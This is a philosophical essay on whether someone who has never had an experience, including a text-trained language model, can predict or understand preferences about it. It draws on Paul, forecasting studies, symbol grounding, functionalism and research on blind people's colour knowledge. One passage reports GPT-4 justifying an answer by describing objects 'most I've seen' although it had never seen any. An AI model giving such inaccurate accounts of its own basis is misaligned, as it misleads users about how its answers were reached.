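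Behaviour can also show people that an experience they have not had is enjoyable. A dog that bounds along a beach with its tail wagging is clearly having a good time, though nobody knows what it is like to be that dog. Someone who has never drunk alcohol can see that a drunk woman is enjoying herself when she laughs and tells her friends how much she loves them.

The last source is resemblance to experiences one has already had. If Mary reads that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, and anchovies and soy sauce have always revolted her, she has good reason to expect to dislike it. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves being around children and doesn't mind the unpleasant tasks has some idea of how much he would value being a parent. Paul now seems to accept part of this. According to Bykvist, she says in the book's afterword that it is more plausible that only some features of an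 experience matter to its value. Someone who has known sleepless nights, strong attachment and devotion to a vulnerable person may therefore be able to judge roughly what parenthood would be worth to her.

The Mystery Closet is an easy case because everyone agrees. In a more realistic example, Mary reads in a guidebook that many people consider durian a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting. Her pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her guards say it is nothing special. Dougherty and colleagues agree that it is hard to turn these reports into a probability, but they deny that the difficulty comes from the experience being new. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody knows how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though toothpaste is familiar.

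Some philosophers think that a person with evidence like this should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The traveller can often still decide. If her chance of loving durian is between 0.5 and 0.7, its expected value is between 3 and 5.8, and durian is the better choice across the whole range. If the range runs from 0.3 to 0.6, it includes the tipping point, so her evidence doesn't settle the choice.

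### Whose reports to use

The traveller's calculation depends heavily on whom she asks. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the groups may disagree. Suppose that among people who share her tastes, only 20% of those who are also very sensitive to smells love durian. If she is one of these smell-sensitive people, durian's expected value falls to −1.2 and she should go back to pineapple.

Pettigrew discusses a person who learns of a survey of parents drawn at random from a population she belongs to. Of those parents, 70% place a high value on being a parent and 30% place a low value on it. With no other evidence, she might reasonably put her own chance of valuing it highly at 70%. But she should give up that estimate if she learned that everyone in the sample had drastically different values from hers in all other parts of life.

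The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks a person who hasn't had an experience may not know even how likely they are to value it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of her view, half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. With parenthood and similar experiences, she may not even know which of her traits put her in an unusual group.

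This is a serious problem, but it applies to evidence in general. A doctor who quotes a survival rate has to decide whether to base it on all patients, patients of the same age, or patients with the same mutation, and she can do that without having had the disease. She can also check her choice of group against what happens to later patients, but someone deciding whether to have a first child cannot do this for herself because she makes that decision only once.

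### Whether a rational chooser has to imagine the outcome

Other critics say that rational choice never required anyone to imagine what it would be like to live through an outcome. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, argues that decision theory covers how to act on the probabilities and preferences a person has, and mostly doesn't cover how she came by them. Many decision theorists would go further and treat values as just a convenient summary of a person's preferences, so that she has no separate values to discover before she chooses. Friedman says that if new experiences make rational choice impossible, it is because of the extra conditions Paul has added.

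Friedman also thinks Paul applies the conditions unevenly. Paul seems to allow that someone who has never been mauled by a shark can rationally prefer not to be. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that this person would find it ecstatic. Friedman sees no reason to take similar possibilities more seriously when someone is deciding whether to have a child.

Paul (2012), in *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, says that decision theory can handle the problem of valuing an experience one has not had if people change how they decide. She criticizes the ordinary practice of choosing by imagining one's future. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, question how ordinary this practice is. In a series of studies, they found that what an outcome would be like was often only a minor consideration in such decisions, alongside others such as money and a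 partner's wishes.

Paul's main answer is that choosing based on other people's reports is inauthentic. She wants people to choose "after assessing our preferences from our first-personal point of view" and then live with the results. In one of her examples, Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy, but decides against having one purely because research suggests that she would be better off childless. Paul finds this bizarre, and thinks Sally has given up her autonomy for the sake of rationality. According to *Transformative Experience*, Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, Paul concedes that testimony can sometimes make a choice rational, but thinks that the choice is then usually inauthentic. She makes an exception where scientists can predict very accurately how good or bad the experience will be, as when someone refuses heroin.

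An experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives some support to her description of how people want to choose. Participants considered a choice between two romantic partners, one a better match on paper and the other someone they got on with better. They strongly favoured the second, even though the researchers stipulated that the participants believed the matching method was accurate.

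But it is hard to see why Sally's choice is less her own because she learned something from other people. She wants to be happy, and she revised her belief about what would make her happy when she met new evidence. Pettigrew contrasts her with someone who obeys the majority, and who would do what it prefers whatever her own tastes were. Sally uses the group as evidence, so she would stop listening to it if she found that its tastes differed from hers. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul conflates two meanings of "first-personal". A choice can be first-personal because it aims at satisfying one's own preferences, or because one makes it by imagining the outcome from the inside. Authenticity plausibly requires the first, and the traveller who asks about durian meets that requirement.

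Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover what parenthood or vampirism is like, even if it turns out badly. Curiosity would be a strange reason to have a child, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two new experiences.

### Experiments on forecasting feelings

Paul assumes that imagination is the right way to find out what an experience would be worth, at least when a person has the memories to do it well. Psychologists have tested how well imagining an event works compared with asking one person who has been through it.

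In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested whether a stranger's report helps people predict how much they will enjoy a speed date. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* gives the fullest account of the design. The researchers sent 33 female undergraduates on five-minute dates with one of eight men. Some of the women first saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then received the other piece of information, so that all of them had the same information when they met him. Afterwards they rated the date. The average gap between prediction and rating was half as large for women who had predicted from the other woman's report as for those who had predicted from the photograph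 and profile. The paper's abstract gives the number of participants as 25, probably because the first woman to meet each man supplied the report and made no prediction.

In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that they expected someone to use to classify them as a positive, neutral or negative personality type. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being assigned each one. The other half made their predictions knowing only how one other student had felt about being assigned the negative type. The researchers then assigned everyone the negative type. The gap between predicted and actual feelings was 63% smaller among students who knew only another student's reaction than among those who had read the descriptions.

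After the dates, 75% of the women still thought the profile would have given them the better prediction, and 84% thought it would for a future date. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that both groups would have preferred the profile and photograph for their next date.

These experiments were small, and neither involved a transformative experience. Undergraduates have met strangers and taken criticism before, so they could draw on many memories to imagine how they would react. In one way this makes the results harder for Paul to explain, because the students predicted badly even with relevant experience. But the experiments can't show that reports work equally well for parenthood, where people's reactions may differ more. The students were also predicting their own reactions from those of other students at the same university, who probably resembled them in many ways.

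The speed-dating result has other possible explanations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Extreme updating* pointed to a 1993 study in which women's ratings of a man moved towards another woman's rating. All the women in Gilbert's experiment saw the stranger's report before their date. If the report influenced how much they enjoyed themselves, it would look more accurate than it was. It may also have improved their predictions simply by showing that these dates were pleasant. The women who saw a profile tended to underestimate their enjoyment, and a good rating of any of the men might have corrected that. Testing whether the report of a particular date matters would require comparing it with the average rating of all the dates.

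Outside a laboratory, people who know how someone reacted to an experience usually also know what the experience was. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, tested how people use both kinds of information. They asked 591 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine having a chronic illness and to predict how happy they would be after a year, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of kidney failure and dialysis. Others learned only that ten people with the condition, which the researchers did not name, reported an average happiness of 6.5. A third group received both. Predictions were highest among people given only the patients' average, lower among those given both, and lowest among those given only the description. Even people given only the average predicted that they would be significantly less happy than the patients were.

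Walsh and Ayton conclude that people are wrong to discount others' experience. Their study shows that people discount it, but it is weaker evidence that doing so is a mistake. None of the respondents fell ill as part of the study, so the researchers judged each prediction by how close it came to 6.5, the figure for ten patients that two of the groups had been shown. If a respondent correctly predicted that she would cope worse than those patients, the study would still have counted her prediction as an error. The patients may also have started using the scale differently after falling ill.

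People's reports of their own experiences also have limits. Gilbert told Harvard Magazine that people are very poor at remembering how happy they were, so it is best to ask someone who had the experience recently. A parent of grown children, for example, may not accurately remember how happy they were during the sleepless first year.

Villiger also describes a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the claim that feelings about new experiences are especially hard to predict, though it doesn't show that people forecast either kind well.

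### Someone who only predicts

Paul is concerned with a person deciding how her own life will go. Suppose a friend of the traveller, who has never eaten durian either, predicts what the traveller will order and whether she will like it. The friend won't have to eat the fruit or live with the result, so she has no choice of her own to make authentically and no reason to rely on imagination alone. If the traveller later relies on the prediction, Paul may object that the traveller chose inauthentically, but that wouldn't make the prediction less accurate.

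The friend has two separate things to predict, what the traveller will order and how she would rate the fruit after eating it. The order depends on what the traveller believes beforehand. If she thinks she has a 0.3 chance of loving durian, she will order pineapple, even if she would in fact love durian. To predict the order, the friend needs to know what the traveller has heard and whom she trusts. Predicting the rating requires reports from people like the traveller. The friend can make both predictions without knowing how durian tastes.

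The two predictions can differ much more when an experience changes people. A person may refuse the vampire's bite in disgust, even though she would have been delighted had she accepted it. Both predictions would be correct, and someone who cared about her would still have to decide which to act on. Villiger quotes a similar pattern from medicine, where people with conditions such as paraplegia and kidney failure consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people do when asked to imagine having the same condition. Someone who had read only the healthy people's answers would underestimate the patients' ratings.

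A language model is in a similar position to the friend. It can learn from what people write that those who hate anchovies usually hate Vegemite too, and so predict other people's tastes without any memory of disliking anchovies itself. It can draw on far more reports than any friend could collect, but choosing the right reference group is as hard for a model as for anyone else, and people who write about an experience may differ from those who don't. National Geographic quotes Gilbert's remark that an alien who knew one person's likes and dislikes would know a great deal about the whole species, which suggests that a predictor might learn a lot from fairly little information.

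In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, Sharadin argues that one can do more than count reports. He thinks what an experience is like for someone depends entirely on what she is like and on other facts about the experience, which people can find out in advance. For example, a first-time parent will lose sleep and money, and if she knows how she copes with both, she can form reasonable expectations. If Sharadin is right, an outsider who knew her well enough could do the same on her behalf, even for an experience that few people like her have reported. If nobody had reported the experience, there would be no testimony to check the prediction against.

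So Paul's argument gives no good reason to think that a third party must have had an experience to predict how others will value it. The argument supports premise 4 better if learning a preference means understanding it. Earlier visitors' praise gives Mary enough reason to enter the Mystery Closet once, but it isn't enough for her to decide whether to pay a high price for a longer stay. For that she would need more detailed reports, for example on whether the pleasure fades, but she still would not need to have been inside.

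## Whether meaning and preference need sensation

The traveller's friend could predict who would like durian without having eaten it because she knew from other food what "sweet" and "rotten" mean, and so understood what people told her. A model trained on text has tasted nothing, so it may not understand the word "sweet". If so, premise 4 (that to learn a preference one must know what it depends on) would rule out understanding for a more basic reason than Paul's, because the model would not have understood any of the reports it read.

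### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how words could mean anything to a machine that has only other words. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She looks up one string of characters and finds more characters, looks those up, and never reaches anything else. If she already speaks another language she might manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, because she knows what the world is like and what people tend to write about. Harnad thought that nobody could learn a first language this way, even with the whole of Chinese literature to read. His argument is roughly this:

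1. A word means something to a system only if its definitions eventually lead to something other than words.
2. In a system that has only text, definitions lead only to more words.
3. So words mean nothing to such a system, though they may mean a lot to the people who read its output.

Harnad's remedy was to connect some words to the senses. A system that can pick out horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it meets. Most words can therefore be learned from definitions. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad put the number of words that must be connected directly at around 1,000, which would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary.

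Someone who knows what moving and standing still feel like may be able to learn "vertigo" from a description, as people can learn "zebra". "Nausea" is harder to describe in terms of other sensations, so it may have to be one of the 1,000 words learned directly through the senses. A model trained only on text has learned no words that way, so on Harnad's view it understands neither "vertigo" nor "nausea".

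But Harnad's requirement is weaker than premise 2, because he asks only for an ability to recognise and handle things. He wrote that a machine with all the human abilities of this kind might still lack subjective meaning, and in *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with the language model GPT-4, he treated consciousness as a separate problem. A robot that could reliably tell when people were about to be sick would have partly grounded "nauseous", whether or not it felt anything. He also saw no reason to demand meaning from a machine that did everything its users wanted with symbols alone, so his argument does not apply to prediction.

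### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to work out the intent from it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. The argument then goes:

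1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it.
2. A model trained only to predict text sees only the language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So such a model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what each will say, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It does well at small talk. When the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. Finally, a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus can't help. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied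 "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

The prediction that text-trained systems would fail at such questions has not held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pointed out that models at the time often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus could also learn a lot about preferences. If the castaway complains for a month that the shellfish make her sick, the octopus can predict that she would rather have coconut.

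The octopus still could not pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, just as Marianna had trouble with her coloured slides. It would have the same trouble if it felt sick one day and wondered whether this was the "nausea" in the messages. But it might work that out. If the feeling came on after it ate bad fish, put it off food and went away when it vomited, "nausea" would be a much better guess than "toothache". This is a reason to doubt premise 3, since knowing how the word relates to other words would help the octopus identify what it refers to.

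The argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could pick up some meaning from data that contain more than ordinary text, such as computer code with tests showing what a program should output for a given input. Human feedback arguably adds something similar, because it records whether a reply did what the person wanted.

### Meaning as a word's role

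In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a word's meaning lies mainly in its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts, rather than in the things the word refers to. "Justice" and "wit" have no object to point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even for "postage stamp", physical features matter little. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent as one. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Someone who knows a word's conceptual role can often work out what the word refers to.

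Piantadosi and Hill think models can recover these roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as an astronomer can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. Text shows only part of what people think, but a partial record can be surprisingly informative. Physicists have shown, for example, that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single quantity over time.

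The word "nauseating" is connected to many causes, effects and behaviors. Spoiled food, boats, early pregnancy and chemotherapy all cause nausea, and the smell of frying makes it worse. People with nausea go pale, lie down and refuse to eat, and they may avoid the dish that caused it for years. People also call flattery nauseating when they want to get away from it. A model that has learned these connections can explain why a patient whose drug causes nausea asks whether she can take it at bedtime.

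Still, it is harder to believe that the role is the whole meaning of "nauseating" than of "postage stamp", because there is no feeling of being a postage stamp for the role to leave out. Piantadosi and Hill can partly accommodate this. They treat reference, colour and valence as optional parts of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They also accept that the octopus lacks some parts of a concept, such as what a coconut looks like. So a model could have the concept of nausea with a part missing. How much is missing depends on whether one can learn how bad nausea is from its relations to other things.

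About half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Reference inherited from other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words must connect to the world, but argue that a text-trained model can meet this condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to someone who handled it. On their view, a language model joins this chain by learning the word from what people wrote.

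They don't think a causal chain is enough, because a representation must also be able to be wrong. Fire causes smoke, for example, but smoke can't be wrong about fire. According to the theories they draw on, an internal state can be wrong only if selection or learning has given it a function that it can fail to perform. Pretraining gives a model's states the function of predicting words, and human feedback can add another. When raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of stating facts correctly, so a false answer is a failure to perform that function.

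If they are right, a model that writes "ginger tea nauseates most people" has said something false about nausea. Harnad would say that only the reader gives the sentence a meaning. Referring to something takes very little knowledge of it. Someone who knows only that uranium is a dangerous metal refers to it as successfully as a physicist does. So if the model's words inherit their reference, its sentences are about nausea, but that does not settle how much the model understands about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that their argument does not address understanding.

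They also doubt that sensory data would solve Harnad's problem. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A model trained on millions of these recordings would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking. But it would still only be predicting the next piece of a recording, so its words would be linked to other representations and not yet to footballs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the connection to things in the world is what matters, and thinks the problem remains unsolved for language models.

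Harnad replied in *Vector Grounding?* that people can learn about uranium from articles only because they have connected enough of their other words directly to things they can see and handle. He said that blind people who learn about colour from the sighted likewise draw on their own experience to understand what they hear. This is a good objection to comparing the model's understanding with a person's, but it is less convincing about reference. If "uranium" refers to uranium because of the people a speaker learned the word from, it is hard to see why she must also be able to recognise the things some of her other words refer to, such as apples.

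### Thinking without senses

The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna thought that a man who came into existence fully grown, floating in empty space, would know that he existed even if he couldn't see and his limbs didn't touch. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) goes further and argues that a being could think without ever having had any senses, bodily ones included, or even mental images. It could prove that there are infinitely many primes, for example. We can conceive of such a being without apparent contradiction, so it is probably possible unless something in the nature of thought rules it out. Chalmers finds no good candidate for this in current philosophy and cognitive science. People do seem to use sensory representations for concepts like "red", but the evidence suggests that they don't for concepts like "two".

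A being of this kind that could also read and write could learn much more. It could acquire the concept of Barack Obama from sentences about him, as most people have. But Chalmers thinks it could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud". Like Mary before her release, it would rely on other speakers or on a mathematical description of how colours relate.

On Chalmers's view, a text-trained model could only partly grasp "nauseating", as with "painful". This concedes a lot to premise 2, but he denies that the gap spreads to everything else the model might think. The patient in the opening example would rather have a day of nausea than a day of vertigo, because the vertigo was worse, unless the nausea would stop her from keeping her medicine down. On his view, a model could lack senses and still fully understand "because", "unless" and "not". It would have trouble with two or three words in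 her explanation, though it would know a great deal about those.

### Preference as a pattern

Functionalists about preference think that having a preference requires less than premise 4 suggests. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which a person wants something if they are inclined to do what would lead to it if their beliefs were true. A fuller account would add emotion and reasoning. The patient chooses the drug that causes nausea, is relieved when the pharmacist has it in stock, dreads being switched to the one that causes vertigo, and concludes that she would accept two days of nausea to avoid one of vertigo. If her preference consists of this pattern of choices, emotions and reasoning, then capturing the pattern is enough to capture the preference.

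A system can capture a pattern by representing it or by having it. A weather forecaster's computer represents the pattern of a storm, but no wind blows inside the computer. In the same way, a language model could represent the patient's pattern accurately, and so understand her preference, without being disposed to avoid vertigo itself. To share her preference, the model would need to have the pattern.

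Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems already have desires in this sense. Researchers at Stanford and Google built a simulated town whose residents ran on a language model. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it wanted the party to happen, whether or not it felt anything. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about language models generally. A small change in a request's wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to find a stable goal behind its behaviour.

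Some philosophers include dispositions to have experiences in the pattern. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this "wide" dispositionalism and say it has fewer defenders. If this view is right, the patient's dread has to be felt, and a system without feelings could not share her preference. The system could still know that she is disposed to feel dread, and when.

Opponents of functionalism can say that the felt quality of vertigo is the reason for the patient's pattern of choices, not part of it. Suppose a man crosses the road every morning just before number 40 to avoid a fierce dog that lives there. A neighbour who has watched him for a year knows the pattern but doesn't know about the dog, so the neighbour is surprised when the dog dies and the man stops crossing. Similarly, someone who had only counted the patient's choices would not foresee what she would do if a pill made vertigo painless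 and pleasant.

This is a good argument against learning preferences from choices alone. But if someone told the neighbour about the dog, he would know why the man crosses and would expect him to stop crossing when the dog died, even if he had never seen it. Patients also write down their reasons, so a model that has read that vertigo feels awful can work out what the pill would do. The model still hasn't felt vertigo, just as the neighbour hasn't seen the dog. This lack of acquaintance supports premise 4 only if it leads to mistakes in new cases, or if acquaintance is itself part of understanding, as some philosophers think it is for moral and aesthetic values.

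Alternatively, the preference may explain the unpleasantness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that most philosophers of wellbeing prefer theories based on attitudes, such as the view that an experience is pleasant when the person wants it, to the theory that all pleasures share a distinctive feeling. A soak in a hot tub, a piece of chocolate cake and a crossword are all pleasant, but they don't feel much alike. If unpleasantness works the same way, nausea is unpleasant because the patient wants it to stop, and a reader can learn how much she wants that from what she says and does. But the patient would naturally say that she wants the nausea to stop because it is unpleasant, and on this theory her answer explains nothing.

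### Swapped colours

A traditional way to test functionalism is to imagine two people who behave alike but have different experiences. Suppose a ripe tomato looks to Ben the way grass looks to Ana, and grass looks to him the way a ripe tomato looks to her. Both learned the word "red" from things like tomatoes, so both call tomatoes red. They also stop at red lights and would rather have a red bicycle than a green one. If preferences are patterns, Ana and Ben have the same preference, but if the felt quality is the reason for the pattern, they have different reasons, because Ana enjoys the look that Ben turns down.

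A model could not discover this difference from anything Ana and Ben wrote, but Ana could not discover it from talking to Ben either. If understanding his choice requires knowing how red looks to him, she doesn't understand it, although her eyesight is perfect. Human eyes and brains may be similar enough for her to safely assume that red looks the same to both of them, but her understanding doesn't seem to depend on that. She knows that he likes the look of red, would probably choose a red lamp too, and would be annoyed if the paint faded. It would be odd to say that she had misunderstood his taste in bicycles because of a difference that neither of them could ever notice. So for colours, premise 4 is too strong if it requires knowing the felt quality itself.

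It isn't clear that an undetectable swap is possible, as Marianna's slides show. Suppose she reads that red and green are each more like yellow and blue than like each other, and that yellow and blue are also very unlike each other. She can then arrange the colour names at the corners of a square, in the order red, yellow, green, blue, and do the same with her slides by looking at them. She can lay one square on the other with the corners matching in eight ways, each of which pairs the names with the slides differently. If she also reads that yellow is the lightest of the four, only two pairings are left, the correct one and one that swaps red and green. If she then reads that people find red more exciting than green, and one of the two remaining slides excites her more, she can pair all four.

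Real colours have many more irregularities of this kind, and each makes it harder to swap two colours without changing what people say about them. But Marianna can use these relations to name her colour experiences only because she has had them. Someone who has never seen colour could learn from them where red belongs among the colours, but not what it looks like. Goldstein and Levinstein note that several different sets of properties can have the same structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that such correspondences are easy to find, so structure alone cannot determine what is represented. This limit also applies to models trained on text, in which researchers have found much of the structure of colour.

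### Swapped pleasure and pain

At first sight, pleasure and pain should be easier to swap than colours, because valence has a simpler structure. Suppose a warm bath scores +3, nausea −3 and vertigo −4. Reversing every sign gives −3, +3 and +4, which leaves the gaps the same. Someone who knew only the sizes of the gaps could not tell whether people loved vertigo or hated it.

People's choices show which sensations they like and dislike. They put up with nausea to get the benefit of a drug, but they run a warm bath for its own sake. Their trade-offs also indicate how strong these preferences are. For example, a patient who would accept two days of nausea to avoid one of vertigo dislikes vertigo more.

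A capable learner would have strong reason to reject a reading that reversed "seek" and "avoid", even if, as a sceptic could object, a model has only the words and might have those the wrong way round too. The reversed reading would make little sense of the rest of the text. People would be trying to burn their hands but would keep putting on oven gloves that stopped them, and they would hope to starve but spend most of their money on food.

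It is harder to say whether the feelings themselves could be swapped while behaviour stayed the same. Suppose that when Cara burns her hand, she feels what other people feel in a warm bath, but she still screams, pulls her hand away and begs for a painkiller. Ben's behaviour made sense despite his swapped colours because he liked the look he chose, but Cara's doesn't make sense if the burn feels pleasant. If she begs because of how the burn feels, it is hard to believe that it feels like a warm bath. If she begs for some other reason, the feeling doesn't influence what she does.

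On the view that an experience is pleasant when the person having it wants it, Cara is impossible, because she wants the feeling to stop and so it is unpleasant. Someone who thinks pleasure is a distinctive feeling can accept that Cara is possible, but must also accept that a person may feel pleasure without being at all attracted to it.

This is a problem for anyone who defends premise 4 by saying that the felt quality is the reason for the pattern. If the awfulness of vertigo makes the patient avoid it, her choices and complaints carry information about how awful it is, and a swap would change them. If the awfulness doesn't affect her choices, her preference doesn't depend on it and so isn't the kind that premise 1 describes. A reader can miss, at most, a quality that could have been different without changing anything she did or said, as with Ana and Ben. Nausea may have such a quality,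 but less about nausea than about red could vary unnoticed, because nausea has a place in the body, comes in waves, and is closely tied to food and vomiting.

But choices are not a perfect guide to valence. People eat chillies that make their eyes water and pay to be frightened by films. Some people with addictions go on seeking a drug they no longer enjoy, and people with pain asymbolia report pain that they don't mind. A model that used only what people approach and avoid would get many of these cases wrong. It would do better if it also used what people say about their choices, such as an addicted person's wish to stop wanting the drug. This fits the fuller version of functionalism, which includes emotion and reasoning in the pattern.

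## What people who lack a sense learn from language

Some real people are in a position similar to Mary's. People born blind have never seen a colour, and people born with a rare insensitivity to pain have never felt most kinds of pain. They hear and read about these things all their lives, so researchers can compare what they have learned with what everyone else knows.

According to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), John Locke believed a person born blind could learn to call marigolds yellow but might think the word described their texture. However, a blind four-year-old called Kelli knew that colours belong to physical things and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. She also knew that milk is white, grass is green and her dog was golden.

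### What blind people know about colour

Some adults who have been blind from birth know which colours are alike. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) describes a study in which researchers asked blind people how similar various colours are, then plotted the answers so that similar colours lay close together. The plot formed the same colour wheel that sighted people's answers produce. Marianna, in her room of arbitrarily coloured furniture, could use such relations to name colours she had seen. The blind participants knew the relations without having seen any colours.

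Blind people also rate the similarity of verbs such as "sparkle" and "glimmer" much as sighted people do. This is weaker evidence that language is enough because, as Ostarek and Bottini point out, a blind person could understand these verbs partly from hearing. The verbs differ mainly in how intense and steady the light is, and sounds can differ in the same ways. Colour is a harder test because no other sense detects it.

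Kim and her colleagues gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared the two groups' piles using a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They also scored how easy each feature was to put into words. A feature scored higher if sighted people described their piles briefly and in the same words as each other.

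| Feature | Match between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Sighted people made a pile of white animals (polar bear, sheep and swan), a pile of pink ones (pig and flamingo), and so on. Blind people's piles showed no such groups and also differed from one another. On average, a blind person's colour piles correlated at 0.18 with other blind people's and 0.12 with the sighted group's, whereas a sighted person's correlated at 0.53 with other sighted people's.

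Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. If blind participants had relied mainly on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which is the easiest feature to describe, but they did not. Colour is hard to infer from the kind of animal, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common. Inference sometimes goes wrong, and half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. It can also be more accurate than looking. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, and most sighted ones said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

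Another possible reason is that the descriptions are poor. In a reply to the study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's language is an unreliable guide to the typical colours of animals. Presumably few people bother to mention that a crow is black. Blind people may also have little reason to remember such facts. They tend to know the colours of fruit and vegetables better. Those are more useful, since a green banana isn't ripe and a black one may be rotten.

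A person learning about preferences from language could have the same trouble with any feature that people seldom mention and nothing else predicts. For example, someone who knew only that durian is a fruit would expect it to smell pleasant unless she had come across other people's complaints.

### Knowing why things have their colours

Kim, Bedny and others later asked blind people why things have the colours they do. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones, according to Barratt in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*. But the National Eye Institute (2021) reports that the blind participants understood why two bananas are likely to be the same colour. They also knew that two cars could easily be different colours. When the researchers described new objects from an imaginary island, blind and sighted people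 reasoned about their colours in similar ways. Bedny told Medical Xpress (2021) that she thinks blind people pick this up from casual conversation and reading.

These participants could extend what they knew to new cases, even though many lacked a basic fact. Understanding a preference requires something close to this ability. The result also means that a few wrong answers about particular colours or tastes are poor evidence that someone has learned only a list of facts.

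Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested this kind of reasoning on manufactured things. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours served a purpose for only one of each pair. Both groups gave higher estimates for those objects. Individual blind people's estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted people's. Sighted people often explained their answers by describing a book they owned. One blind participant said that fairy tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention".

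The researchers put the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, whose estimates correlated at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. They then looked at how many more colours an object such as a fairy tale book received than its plainer partner. GPT-4's differences correlated more strongly with blind people's (0.60) than with sighted people's (0.23). Blind people's differences also correlated with sighted people's (0.51), and Hauptman and her colleagues take these results as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour from language in partly different ways. With only 30 pairs, though, the gap between 0.23 and 0.51 could easily be chance. GPT-4's explanations do little to show how it reached its answers. For example, it justified its estimate for the instruction manual by describing "most I've seen", although it had never seen one.

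### Knowing a colour and using it

Blind people may know an object's colour without giving it much weight. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables. But unlike sighted people, they didn't use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. A language model could have a similar weakness with preferences. When asked, it might correctly rank vertigo as worse than nausea, but not use that ranking when recommending a drug to someone who hasn't raised the subject.

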